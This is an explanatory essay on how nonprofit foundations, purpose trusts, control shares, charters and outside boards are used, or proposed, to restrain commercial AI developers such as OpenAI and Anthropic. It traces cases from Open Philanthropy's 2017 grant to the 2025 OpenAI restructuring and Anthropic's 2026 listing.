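# Foundation-governed AI labs: philanthropic funders, charters and trusts as a control on AI development

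## What it means for a foundation to govern an AI company

Some companies that build advanced AI answer, at least on paper, to a body that is not meant to make a profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, answers to a charity called the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust whose members choose most of its directors. These arrangements are usually called foundation control or nonprofit governance. They are meant to give someone the power to tell an AI company to stop, even when stopping would cost its investors money.

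In an ordinary company, the board of directors can order a stop to AI development, but the board is elected by shareholders, who would lose money if it did. Foundation control is an attempt to remove this conflict of interest by giving the choice of directors to someone whose income does not depend on the company's profits.

The question became more pressing on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. It raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that day to pace the training and release of its systems for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI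 safety after record IPO*. Legal experts who spoke to NPR were less sure, because delaying a model may hurt a listed company's share price. One of them, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, described a possible dispute in which a very advanced model is ready and somebody wants to hold it back for a couple of months of extra tests. Amodei's promise would settle such a dispute only while he remains chief executive and stands by it, and after that the outcome would depend on who has the legal power to decide.

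### The legal tools

A foundation is a nonprofit body with a stated purpose and no owners. It may hold shares in a company or give grants, but it may not distribute its surplus as profit. Foundations have long controlled large businesses in Europe. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) gives the example of Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the makers of well-known diabetes and weight-loss drugs and spends its income on research and health. Americans use the word more loosely. According to the Chronicle, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that most large foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year.

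In a trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of someone else, such as the children of a family. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, and its trustees must use what they hold to further that goal. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust.

Directors and trustees have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a body, its purpose or its beneficiaries. The decisions they can justify depend on whom or what the duty serves. If a director of an ordinary American company gives up a billion dollars of sales to protect strangers, she has to defend the decision as good for the stockholders in the long run. If she sat on the board of a foundation whose purpose was to protect those strangers, she could defend the same decision as fulfilling her duty.

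The public benefit corporation (PBC) sits between the two, as a for-profit company whose directors must weigh more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before listing, names three things they must balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a specific public benefit, in Anthropic's case the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI Group, the business under the OpenAI Foundation, is also a PBC. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the form "allows" a board to pursue all of these together. That word seems accurate, because a duty to balance lets directors accept a costly pause without obliging them to order one. Unless the company arranges otherwise, its ordinary stockholders still elect the directors.

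A company's governance arrangements depend on its certificate of incorporation, which outsiders easily confuse with a mission charter. The certificate is the legal document that creates a US company and fixes its purpose, its classes of shares and their voting rights. A mission charter, such as the OpenAI Charter of 2018, is a published statement of principles that a lab says it will follow. Managers can rewrite a mission charter by themselves, but they generally need votes of the board and the stockholders to amend the certificate. A company also uses the certificate to create a control share, a special class of stock that carries the right to elect or remove directors, regardless of its holder's share of the profits.

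A foundation has no owners, so nobody with money at stake will sue when its directors neglect its purpose. American law leaves this oversight largely to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who protects charitable assets on behalf of the public. In the 1990s, the Chronicle recounts, nonprofit health insurers in California could become for-profit companies only if their charitable assets remained permanently dedicated to the public good. Those deals created separate institutions such as the California Endowment. On the same principle, the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for a year and allowed it in October 2025 in return for commitments. Anthropic began as a company, so when it listed its shares, neither attorney general had a former charity's assets to protect.

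### How a body that owns no profits can pick the board

Tern Labs, an invented company, has 100 ordinary shares and one control share. Investors and staff hold the ordinary shares, which have one vote each and receive all of the profit. The Tern Foundation holds the control share, which pays no dividend and would earn nothing if somebody bought the company. Tern's certificate of incorporation provides for five directors. The control share elects three of them and the ordinary shares elect two.

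In March Tern has a new model ready for release. Its testers have seen behaviour they cannot explain and ask for three more months, which will cost $200 million in profit. Every ordinary shareholder wants to release now. Their 100 votes elect two directors, who vote to release, but the three directors chosen by the Foundation vote to wait, so Tern waits. The delay costs the ordinary shareholders $2 million a share and costs the Foundation nothing. If the chief executive released the model anyway, the three could dismiss him, and if one of them wavered, the Foundation could replace her.

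This works because votes and profits are separate rights, which a certificate can assign to different people. But the Foundation only chooses the people who supervise Tern's managers; it does not run the company. It cannot make investors put in more money or stop engineers from leaving. The control share also may not last, since a certificate can let a large majority of the other holders cancel it.

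Anthropic's real structure is close to Tern's. Its registration statement describes Class T stock, which gives the trust no economic rights but lets it elect a majority of the board. It also describes a second special share, Class F, for a company that Amodei and his six co-founders own. Class F has no economic rights either, but it carries 50.1% of the votes on the directors the trust does not elect. This kind of share will therefore lock in a founder's power as readily as a charity's.

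The OpenAI Foundation has both a financial stake in OpenAI and power over its board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, in ordinary stock whose value rises and falls with the company's, while its power over the board comes from separate voting rights that nobody else has. Microsoft held slightly more stock, roughly 27%, but its stake gives it no right to appoint directors.

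### Who elects the boards today

Three other leading developers have no foundation above them. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and answers to Alphabet's board. In Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the board advised stockholders to reject a proposal on its oversight of AI, arguing that the full board is already responsible for AI risk. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has owned his AI company, xAI, since February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Meta develops its models in-house. The figures for Meta below come from shareholders who want to abolish its unequal voting rights, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

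| AI developer | Who elects the board | What the power rests on | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group | Special voting rights that only the Foundation holds | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders effectively choose the other three | Class T stock for the trust; one Class F share for the founders | Anthropic; NPR |
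| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Alphabet's voting stockholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a majority between them | 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes in April 2026 | Alphabet |
| Meta | Meta's stockholders, among whom Mark Zuckerberg has a majority | Over 61% of the votes, with 14% of the economic interest | PRI |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk, in effect, for every seat | About 82% of the votes after the June 2026 listing | SpaceX |

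The Meta figure comes from critics, but Meta's own share count supports it. Meta's Class B shares have ten votes each, as the Illinois State Treasurer (2026) noted in a letter urging fellow stockholders to demand separate vote counts for each class. The 342 million Class B shares that Meta reported present at its May 2026 meeting therefore carried about 61% of all the votes that stockholders could have cast. At SpaceX, Class B holders, of whom Musk is the largest, may elect 51% of the directors for as long as one Class B share exists, so his control does not depend on the size of his total vote. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026) objected to this arrangement in June.

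The OpenAI row also needs a qualification. Not For Private Gain's *November update* interprets the 2025 documents as giving the Foundation the sole right to hire OpenAI Group's directors, but only a shared right to fire them.

Founders control the bottom three companies. Page and Brin, voting together, can outvote every other stockholder, and Zuckerberg and Musk can each do so alone. A founder with a secure majority can order an expensive pause, but he has a great deal of his own money in the company, and nobody can make him order one. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a body with a legal purpose other than profit chooses most or all of the directors, and supporters of foundation control think this difference matters.

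### The argument in seven premises

Supporters of foundation governance rarely write out their full argument. It seems to need seven premises, which the rest of the text tests, mostly using OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

1. Profit and competition push labs to take risks that the public would refuse. A lab that releases first collects the gains, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who own no part of it. An investor can lose only the money she put in. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Anthropic itself warned prospective investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Whether the public would refuse the gamble is a further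 claim, because the public also stands to gain from things like new medicines.

2. A body with no profit motive would choose better. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. That takes away one reason for choosing badly. The premise also assumes that the trustees have some reason to choose well.

3. The law can give that body binding power. This is a claim about formal control, meaning what the documents allow an overseer to do. Tern's control share is the simplest version.

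4. The body can use its power against resistance. Practical control is what an overseer can do without others defeating or reversing it, and it may be much less than the documents promise. NPR puts the combined stake of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, and Tallarita warned that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees' control rights. Creditors may matter as well: the company is unprofitable and carries $6.2 billion of debt, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

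5. The body stays independent of the company. Somebody has to choose the overseers, pay them and brief them, and the company has an interest in how all of that goes. Independence on the day of founding is the easy part. The premise requires it ten years later, after the company has become enormous and the first overseers have left.

6. The body knows enough. Any decision to hold back a model turns on test results, and the company's own staff produce most of those. An overseer who hears of a danger a week after the release has lost the chance to prevent it. The time for learning may also be getting shorter. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding by the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research that Anthropic now develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year earlier.

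7. The body's judgement of the danger is sound. Overseers can approve a model that goes on to do great harm. They can also halt one that would have done none, and lose whatever good it would have brought. The premise is hardest to assess for what one might call a worried overseer: a funder, trustee or director who already believes that the technology may cause a catastrophe.

If all seven hold, foundation control should make AI development safer than control by investors or founders would. If some fail, the damage depends on which. A foundation with no usable power changes little, apart from giving the public some false comfort. One with real power and poor judgement could be worse than no foundation, since it would block harmless models or allow the release of dangerous ones with a charity's approval. Stronger legal rights for the overseer therefore help only if the overseer also has the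 knowledge and judgement to use them.

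## Proposals, from the advising funder to the nonprofit lab

Philanthropists can influence AI development in several ways, which give them very different amounts of power. A donor may only get to speak in meetings. An outside board may have a contract with the developer, a foundation may choose the developer's directors, or a charity may run the lab itself. More power over a lab generally costs more, and fewer developers will agree to it.

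### The funder who advises

An advising funder adds mentoring, contacts or a board seat to its grant but owns no part of the lab. The practice comes from venture philanthropy, a 1990s movement that wanted foundations to learn from venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, sit on their boards and advise their managers for years. In *Virtuous Capital*, a Harvard Business Review article, Letts, Ryan and Grossman (1997) urged foundations to pay for what nonprofits need as organisations, and not only for new programmes. The article became the movement's manifesto, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Venturing a Bet on Giving*. Letts, Ryan and Grossman were concerned that grants were too short. Of more than 35,000 grants that foundations made in 1995 in the five states with the most foundations, only 5.2% ran for longer than a year.

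A writer who had worked in both venture capital and philanthropy called the comparison between them seriously misleading in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Venture Capital and Philanthropy* (1999), and argued that the venture capitalist's tools would not work for a foundation. There was little research to settle the matter. According to *The Construction and Evolution of Venture Philanthropy*, most of the detailed writing came from practitioners, many of whom were defending the method or explaining how to use it.

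The comparison with venture capitalists is weak for anyone hoping to restrain an AI lab, because donors don't own any of it. A venture capitalist's advice carries weight because she owns part of the company, which may need more of her money next year. A donor who gives the same sum has one vote among several if she sits on the board, and beyond that can only threaten to stop giving. That threat is serious if her grant covers a third of the lab's budget, but close to worthless if it covers a thousandth.

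### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research lab less than two years old. Under the agreement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed this larger grant in response. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), most of the benefit would come from the partnership, and the case for the grant depended on it.

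Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few organisations openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its technical advisers thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It believed such labs would largely determine whether people could do good technical work on AI safety and whether other researchers took that work seriously. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI might have far more influence on the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy also doubted that anybody could plan well for events ten years away, so it valued being close enough to react. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect.

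Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), the study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy described no veto over OpenAI's projects and no right to keep the seat after the funding ended, so Karnofsky would have to rely on persuasion.

Open Philanthropy disclosed some close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were among the technical advisers whose views helped the foundation decide which labs mattered. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the public explanation of the grant before it appeared. Disclosure let readers discount the foundation's judgement, though it did not make that judgement more independent. But few people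 in 2017 knew much about both advanced AI and its dangers, so a funder that refused to consult its friends might have found few other advisers.

Open Philanthropy promised informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years to assess whether the partnership had changed anything concrete at OpenAI. Karnofsky held his seat on OpenAI's board for a few years, until 2021. By then Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

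Critics attacked the grant almost at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else from the deal, which he thought was the endorsement. A funder known for worrying about AI risk would publicly back the project and get a board seat in return. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so the rest of the field could see whom the foundation favoured.

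Later critics added that OpenAI had sped up AI development and the excitement around it, leaving the world less time to prepare. If they are right, the grant gave a cautious funder's endorsement to a lab that was making the race worse. A reputation for caution helps a lab hire. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman offered jobs to ten leading researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. Many of the researchers drawn to OpenAI feared what unchecked AI might do. Those hires came before the grant, so Open Philanthropy was not responsible for them, but they show how its endorsement might have helped with later ones.

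Karnofsky has agreed in an interview that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He described the board seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. A less official defence appears in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. An anonymous respondent there recalled that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had invited Open Philanthropy to join in and would not have minded a refusal, rather than selling a seat to close a deal. A commenter below described Karnofsky as making room for safety and governance concerns and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them, but conceded that his influence would be hard to prove. The commenter also said it was a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant.

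This defence answers the charge that Open Philanthropy's money created OpenAI, but not Hoffman's objection, since a lab that did not need the money could still benefit from the endorsement. It also weakens the original case for the grant, because Open Philanthropy would have had little leverage over a lab that did not need its money.

### How much leverage $10 million bought

OpenAI relied mainly on donations in its early years, so they roughly indicate what it could spend. It received about $137 million in its first four years, or about $34 million a year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Roughly a third of the total came from Elon Musk. The table compares one yearly payment from Open Philanthropy with this average and with later sums. The two training costs also come from the Chronicle. The last row assumes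 annual revenue of $20 billion, well below the figures for OpenAI in recent press reports.

| Compared with | Amount | $10 million as a share of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's average yearly donations in its first four years | about $34 million | 29% |
| Cost of training GPT-3, a model from 2020 | $4.6 million | 217% |
| Cost of training OpenAI's latest model, as of early 2025 | over $100 million | under 10% |
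| An assumed yearly revenue | $20 billion | 0.05% |

The first row is evidence against Hoffman's suggestion that the money hardly mattered. Open Philanthropy was supplying about 29% of OpenAI's gifts, and one yearly payment of $10 million would have paid for training GPT-3 twice. OpenAI's founders included people rich enough to replace the money, but losing it suddenly would have been awkward. At an annual revenue of $20 billion, OpenAI would take in the same amount in about four and a half hours.

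A donor would have to give about $5.8 billion a year to provide the same 29% share of that revenue. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. The next funder on the list, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million in 2025 and expected to give $350 million in 2026. If Coefficient Giving put its whole 2026 AI safety budget into OpenAI, it would provide only about a sixth of the $5.8 billion. An advising funder therefore has to get involved early, while the lab is poor, and its leverage shrinks as the lab succeeds, which is when the lab's mistakes matter most.

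A funder can also buy shares. In 2024 Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, took an ownership stake in Anthropic with the stated aim of maintaining its ethical commitments, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. Shares, unlike grants, do not expire. But a small shareholder has few votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Owning shares also gives the funder a financial reason to want the company to grow.

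### An outside board with a contract

An outside oversight board's power would come from a contract, so the board does not need to be a large part of the lab's budget. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) examined the choices a company would face in setting one up. Such a board could advise the directors, review model releases, commission outside tests or take reports of danger from worried employees. Whether it could hold back a model depends largely on whether it is legally separate from the company and whether its decisions are binding.

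If the board's members are employees, they can more easily learn what is happening in the company, but managers can disband the board whenever they like. If the board is a separate body, such as a nonprofit, the company can sign a contract to follow the board's decisions and pay a penalty if it does not. Schuett and his co-authors note that the board still cannot force the company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence of disobedience is liability under the contract.

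Suppose that Tern Labs, the invented company from the previous section, has no foundation above it, only a contract that lets an outside board delay a release and sets a $50 million penalty for ignoring the board. The board asks for the three extra months of testing, which would cost Tern $200 million in profit. Tern can release the model, pay the penalty and come out $150 million ahead. The contract restrains Tern only if the penalty is larger than the cost of waiting, which rises as the company grows. Tern's managers would have to agree to such a penalty in advance, against their own commercial interest. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to make such a strong commitment.

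They also paid attention to rules that look like formalities. A board that needs too large a majority to act will tend to do nothing, and one that can meet only when the company asks will miss emergencies. Members should choose their own successors, since otherwise the company could change the board's direction over time. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and the company's dislike of a decision should never count as such a reason. None of the outside boards they looked at seemed to require full-time work, but reviewing a complicated model before release could easily need it.

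The real boards have a mixed record. Google announced an eight-member AI advisory council and shut it down a week later, after a fight over who had been appointed. Axon, the company that makes Taser stun guns, had an eleven-member ethics board that officially met only twice a year. Nine members resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first. Resigning in public put pressure on Axon, but a board can do this only once.

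Meta's Oversight Board has more power, and as of 2023 it was the only such board that could make binding decisions. Meta finances a purpose trust and appoints its trustees. The trust finances a company that hires the board's members, who can overrule Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. This shows that a large technology company will sometimes accept a binding outside ruling. But reversing a decision about one post has little effect on Meta, and a three-month delay to a new AI model would be much harder to accept.

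A foundation could improve on this by funding the board, so that its members' salaries would not come from the company they judge. The same board could serve several developers, which Schuett and colleagues thought would let it build up expertise and spread its costs. The foundation would still need the developers to sign the contract and hand over their test results.

### A foundation in control, or a separate one with the money

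A foundation that holds a controlling share can replace the directors of a company that ignores it. OpenAI adopted this kind of control in 2019, when it created a business with capped returns for investors and left the nonprofit's board in charge. In December 2024 it proposed to separate the business from the nonprofit. The resulting argument lasted most of the following year and was partly about whether an AI company's parent charity should have control, money or both.

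The consumer group Public Citizen thought that the existing nonprofit should have neither. In *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, co-president Robert Weissman argued that the nonprofit could not bargain fairly over the price of its own control. Altman sat on the nonprofit's board and ran the business, so he would be negotiating for both sides, and the board had discussed giving him shares in the business. Weissman also objected to paying the nonprofit in shares. At the valuation of the time, $30 billion of stock would have been about 20% of the company, and a charity with that much of its wealth in OpenAI would find it hard to put anything above OpenAI's share price.

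In January 2025, a coalition of Californian charities and foundations also urged the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to use the conversions of California's health insurers as a precedent for OpenAI's. Bonta had already asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). The coalition described the insurers' conversions in San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025). Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary in 1993 and, under pressure from regulators, later agreed to fund two independent foundations with more than $3 billion in cash and stock. Health Net gave a new foundation $300 million in cash and 80% of the stock in the converted company.

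On April 9, 2025, the coalition filed a formal petition, which obliged Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). More than fifty organisations asked him to calculate the market value of the nonprofit's assets and direct OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* puts the assets at up to $300 billion. That was also the valuation of the entire business, so the upper figure leaves nothing for Microsoft and the other investors. Some signatories might have hoped for grants from the new charities, although several knew from experience how such conversions work. One signatory, the California Wellness Foundation, was created through the Health Net deal.

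The coalition's leaders did not object to OpenAI becoming an ordinary company. Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that they mainly wanted a proper accounting of the assets and an independent body to hold them. The comparison with health insurers seems weakest on this point. The foundations that came out of those deals were meant to spend money for the public's benefit, and they could do that without any say over what the insurers sold. With advanced AI, much of the feared harm would come from the product. If the Tern Foundation gave up its control share for $10 billion in cash, it could fund a great deal of safety research, but Tern would release its untested model in March because the foundation could no longer stop it.

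Public Citizen's later position deals with this better. By September 2025 OpenAI had dropped the plan to separate and proposed that the nonprofit keep control and also receive a stake worth $100 billion. In Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Weissman asked the two attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give both its shares and its controlling interest to new charities. Nonprofit control would survive, but different people would exercise it. As a fallback, he asked that at least the $100 billion go elsewhere. That would protect the money but leave control with a board that Weissman regarded as a rubber stamp. Even his main proposal would need somebody to choose the new charities' directors, who would be taking charge of a very complicated company they didn't know.

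In April 2025 OpenAI convened its own advisory commission, whose members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who had led the California Endowment, one of the two Blue Cross foundations. OpenAI gave them 90 days for a first report, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem*. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations and supported nonprofit control. It wanted directors who put the public mission first, strict rules on conflicts of interest, and regular public reports on whether the nonprofit was achieving its purpose. It also considered continuing oversight by the attorneys general a strength. It said the nonprofit should pay for independent safety research and for trusted outsiders to try to make AI systems misbehave.

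The commission also asked for guaranteed funding from the business, which the nonprofit needed. The nonprofit had reported only $23 million in assets in 2023, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. That was less than Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, and too little to test a frontier model without the company's help.

The commission was vague about control. It called for "a mandate to prioritize humanity over velocity or valuation" but did not say who could stop a release or on what evidence. Most of its report is about grants, for example to community organisers, schools and artists. Its members avoided Altman to protect their independence, though OpenAI had chosen them and was free to ignore their advice. OpenAI's board thanked the commission for valuable input and promised to keep listening, but did not commit to any particular recommendation.

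When the two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead that October, the OpenAI Foundation kept both control and the money. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told reporters there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest here", according to LAist. The coalition, by then called EyesOnOpenAI, was still campaigning in May 2026, when it cited evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and asked Bonta to order an independent valuation before OpenAI sold shares to the public and to check whether the Foundation's governance guards against conflicts of interest, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

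### A lab that is itself a nonprofit

A charity has the most control over an AI lab when it runs the lab itself, because there are no shareholders to object if its directors cancel a project. OpenAI began this way in 2015, and its move to outside investors four years later has made donors suspicious of other nonprofit labs. Stella Biderman, who leads a small nonprofit lab called EleutherAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that large foundations often ask her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" when she seeks funding.

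The suspicion is reasonable, because the pressure that changed OpenAI has since grown. EleutherAI had a yearly budget of under $3 million when a venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for it if it gave up its nonprofit status. Biderman declined, but EleutherAI has stopped trying to build the largest open models and now works on how AI systems make decisions and on training data that other researchers use. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Allen Institute for AI as a nonprofit in 2014 and endowed it with $125 million. It has also turned towards work that companies neglect, such as software that detects illegal fishing.

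The most prominent recent attempt is LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched in Montreal in June 2025. According to The Decoder, Bengio made it a nonprofit to shield its research from commercial and government pressure. He has said he doubts that commercial labs such as OpenAI will stay true to their original missions. LawZero is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system with no memory or goals of its own. Most technology companies are instead building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). If Bengio is right that the danger comes from giving AI goals, a lab that doesn't need to sell agents is a sensible place to develop the alternative.

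LawZero started with nearly $30 million from donors who included Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. A grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to more than $35 million in August 2025, according to LawZero. That is generous for a research group, but only about a third of what OpenAI was spending to train a single model by early 2025. Although LawZero's directors have complete control over the lab, they have none over OpenAI or Anthropic, so the project will reduce the danger from those companies only if they adopt its methods or governments require them to.

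A shortage of money could also push LawZero towards new backers with their own aims. In early 2026, the Canadian government reportedly signed a letter of intent to support it. Public money would relieve the shortage but could bring back some of the government pressure that Bengio wanted to avoid.

Cheaper training would improve the prospects of every nonprofit lab. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claimed to have spent about $6 million on training the chatbot that startled the industry in early 2025, a sum that some charities could raise. But the cost of training excludes salaries and failed experiments, and a company that learns to train models cheaply can still use a larger budget to train better ones.

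### Funders who stay outside

Most foundations cannot afford a lab and have no prospect of controlling one. Mike Kubzansky, head of Omidyar Network, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that philanthropy could not compete with companies on capital spending but could pay for the "seat belts and catalytic converters", such as tools to detect faked videos and ways to audit AI models. Omidyar Network also supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general about OpenAI.

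In October 2025 it joined nine other foundations, including the Ford, MacArthur and Mellon foundations, in a coalition called Humanity AI. They committed $500 million over five years to reduce developers' control over AI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). Each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the protection of artists, work and personal security. The members planned to coordinate their grants at first and then pool money in a fund under Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors.

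Humanity AI has committed $100 million a year, which is a lot by philanthropic standards. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, estimated that all private American foundations together gave a little over $300 million to AI programmes from 2018 to 2023, or about $50 million a year. Only about a third of that went to governance and policy. But Humanity AI's five areas mostly concern how AI affects people once it is in use, and none is directly about whether a lab should train or release a dangerous model.

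Harris and Deb had a more ambitious plan for outside money. They wanted foundations to start an international AI institution immediately, without waiting for governments to negotiate one. It would bring together legal and technical experts, help governments avoid writing incompatible rules, and publish what it learned as it went. Deb worked at Omidyar Network, so he was partly addressing his own profession. The plan could move quickly, and no developer could block it by refusing to sign. But the institution could not order a company to do anything, and would depend on governments to turn its advice into law.

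Funders can still influence the labs by supporting outside groups that appeal to an official with legal power. EyesOnOpenAI claims to have been one of the driving forces behind Bonta's investigation and OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI was also facing Delaware's attorney general and Musk's lawsuit, so the group cannot take all the credit. But its members may well have helped to preserve the nonprofit's power over the company, even though they had no seat on OpenAI's board and no contract with it. They did not get the independent charity they had asked for, because Bonta did not insist on one.

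## What a written mission can bind a company to do

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It has put that mission in a published charter, in the legal documents of both the nonprofit and the business, and in its agreements with California and Delaware. If someone thinks OpenAI has betrayed the mission, their chances of stopping it depend heavily on which of these documents they can cite.

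The OpenAI Charter of 2018 has the least legal force. OpenAI can rewrite it without anyone else's consent, and members of the public have no contract to sue under if the company ignores it.

A written mission binds a company more strongly when it is in the certificate of incorporation, because directors owe legal duties under that document. The certificate of OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, commits it to the mission rather than to "the private gain of any person", according to *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. The Foundation's directors must therefore put the mission first, and the attorneys general can sue them if they don't. OpenAI Group has the same mission in its certificate, but it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors would normally balance the mission against stockholders' returns. They have a stronger duty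 to the mission only if the certificate makes it their primary duty, as Not For Private Gain warned before the restructuring.

A promise to a public authority, such as the 2025 agreements, gives an official, and nobody else, the right to enforce it in court. The official can also agree to release the company from it.

| Text | Who can change it | Who can go to court over it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Charter | OpenAI | Nobody directly, though the attorneys general can hold OpenAI to its promise to publish it |
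| The Foundation's certificate | The Foundation's board | The attorneys general |
| OpenAI Group's certificate | Its board and stockholders; a change of mission also needs the Foundation's written approval | Stockholders with a large enough holding; the attorneys general only indirectly, through the Foundation |
| California's 2025 agreement | OpenAI and the attorney general, if both consent | The attorney general |

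### The Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI published its Charter when it was still a nonprofit without investors. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI says it will try to build such systems itself, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build them. It then sets out four principles.

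OpenAI committed, in the "broadly distributed benefits" section of its charter, to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or concentrate too much power. It added that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A company can't create a fiduciary duty by announcing one on its website, and no court would let a member of the public sue for breach of this one. OpenAI also expected to need a lot of money and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and backers, but it didn't name any conflict that it would refuse to accept.

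In the "technical leadership" section of its charter, OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI because advocating for good policy and safety would not be enough. This principle can justify almost any release. For example, a manager who wants to launch a model early can say that the revenue will keep OpenAI at the cutting edge, and that the mission depends on its staying there.

The "cooperative orientation" principle in OpenAI's Charter commits it to work with other institutions and provide public goods. In 2018 that meant publishing most of its research. But the Charter also says that OpenAI expects to publish less in the future because of safety and security concerns, so OpenAI could stop publishing almost entirely and still claim to be following the Charter.

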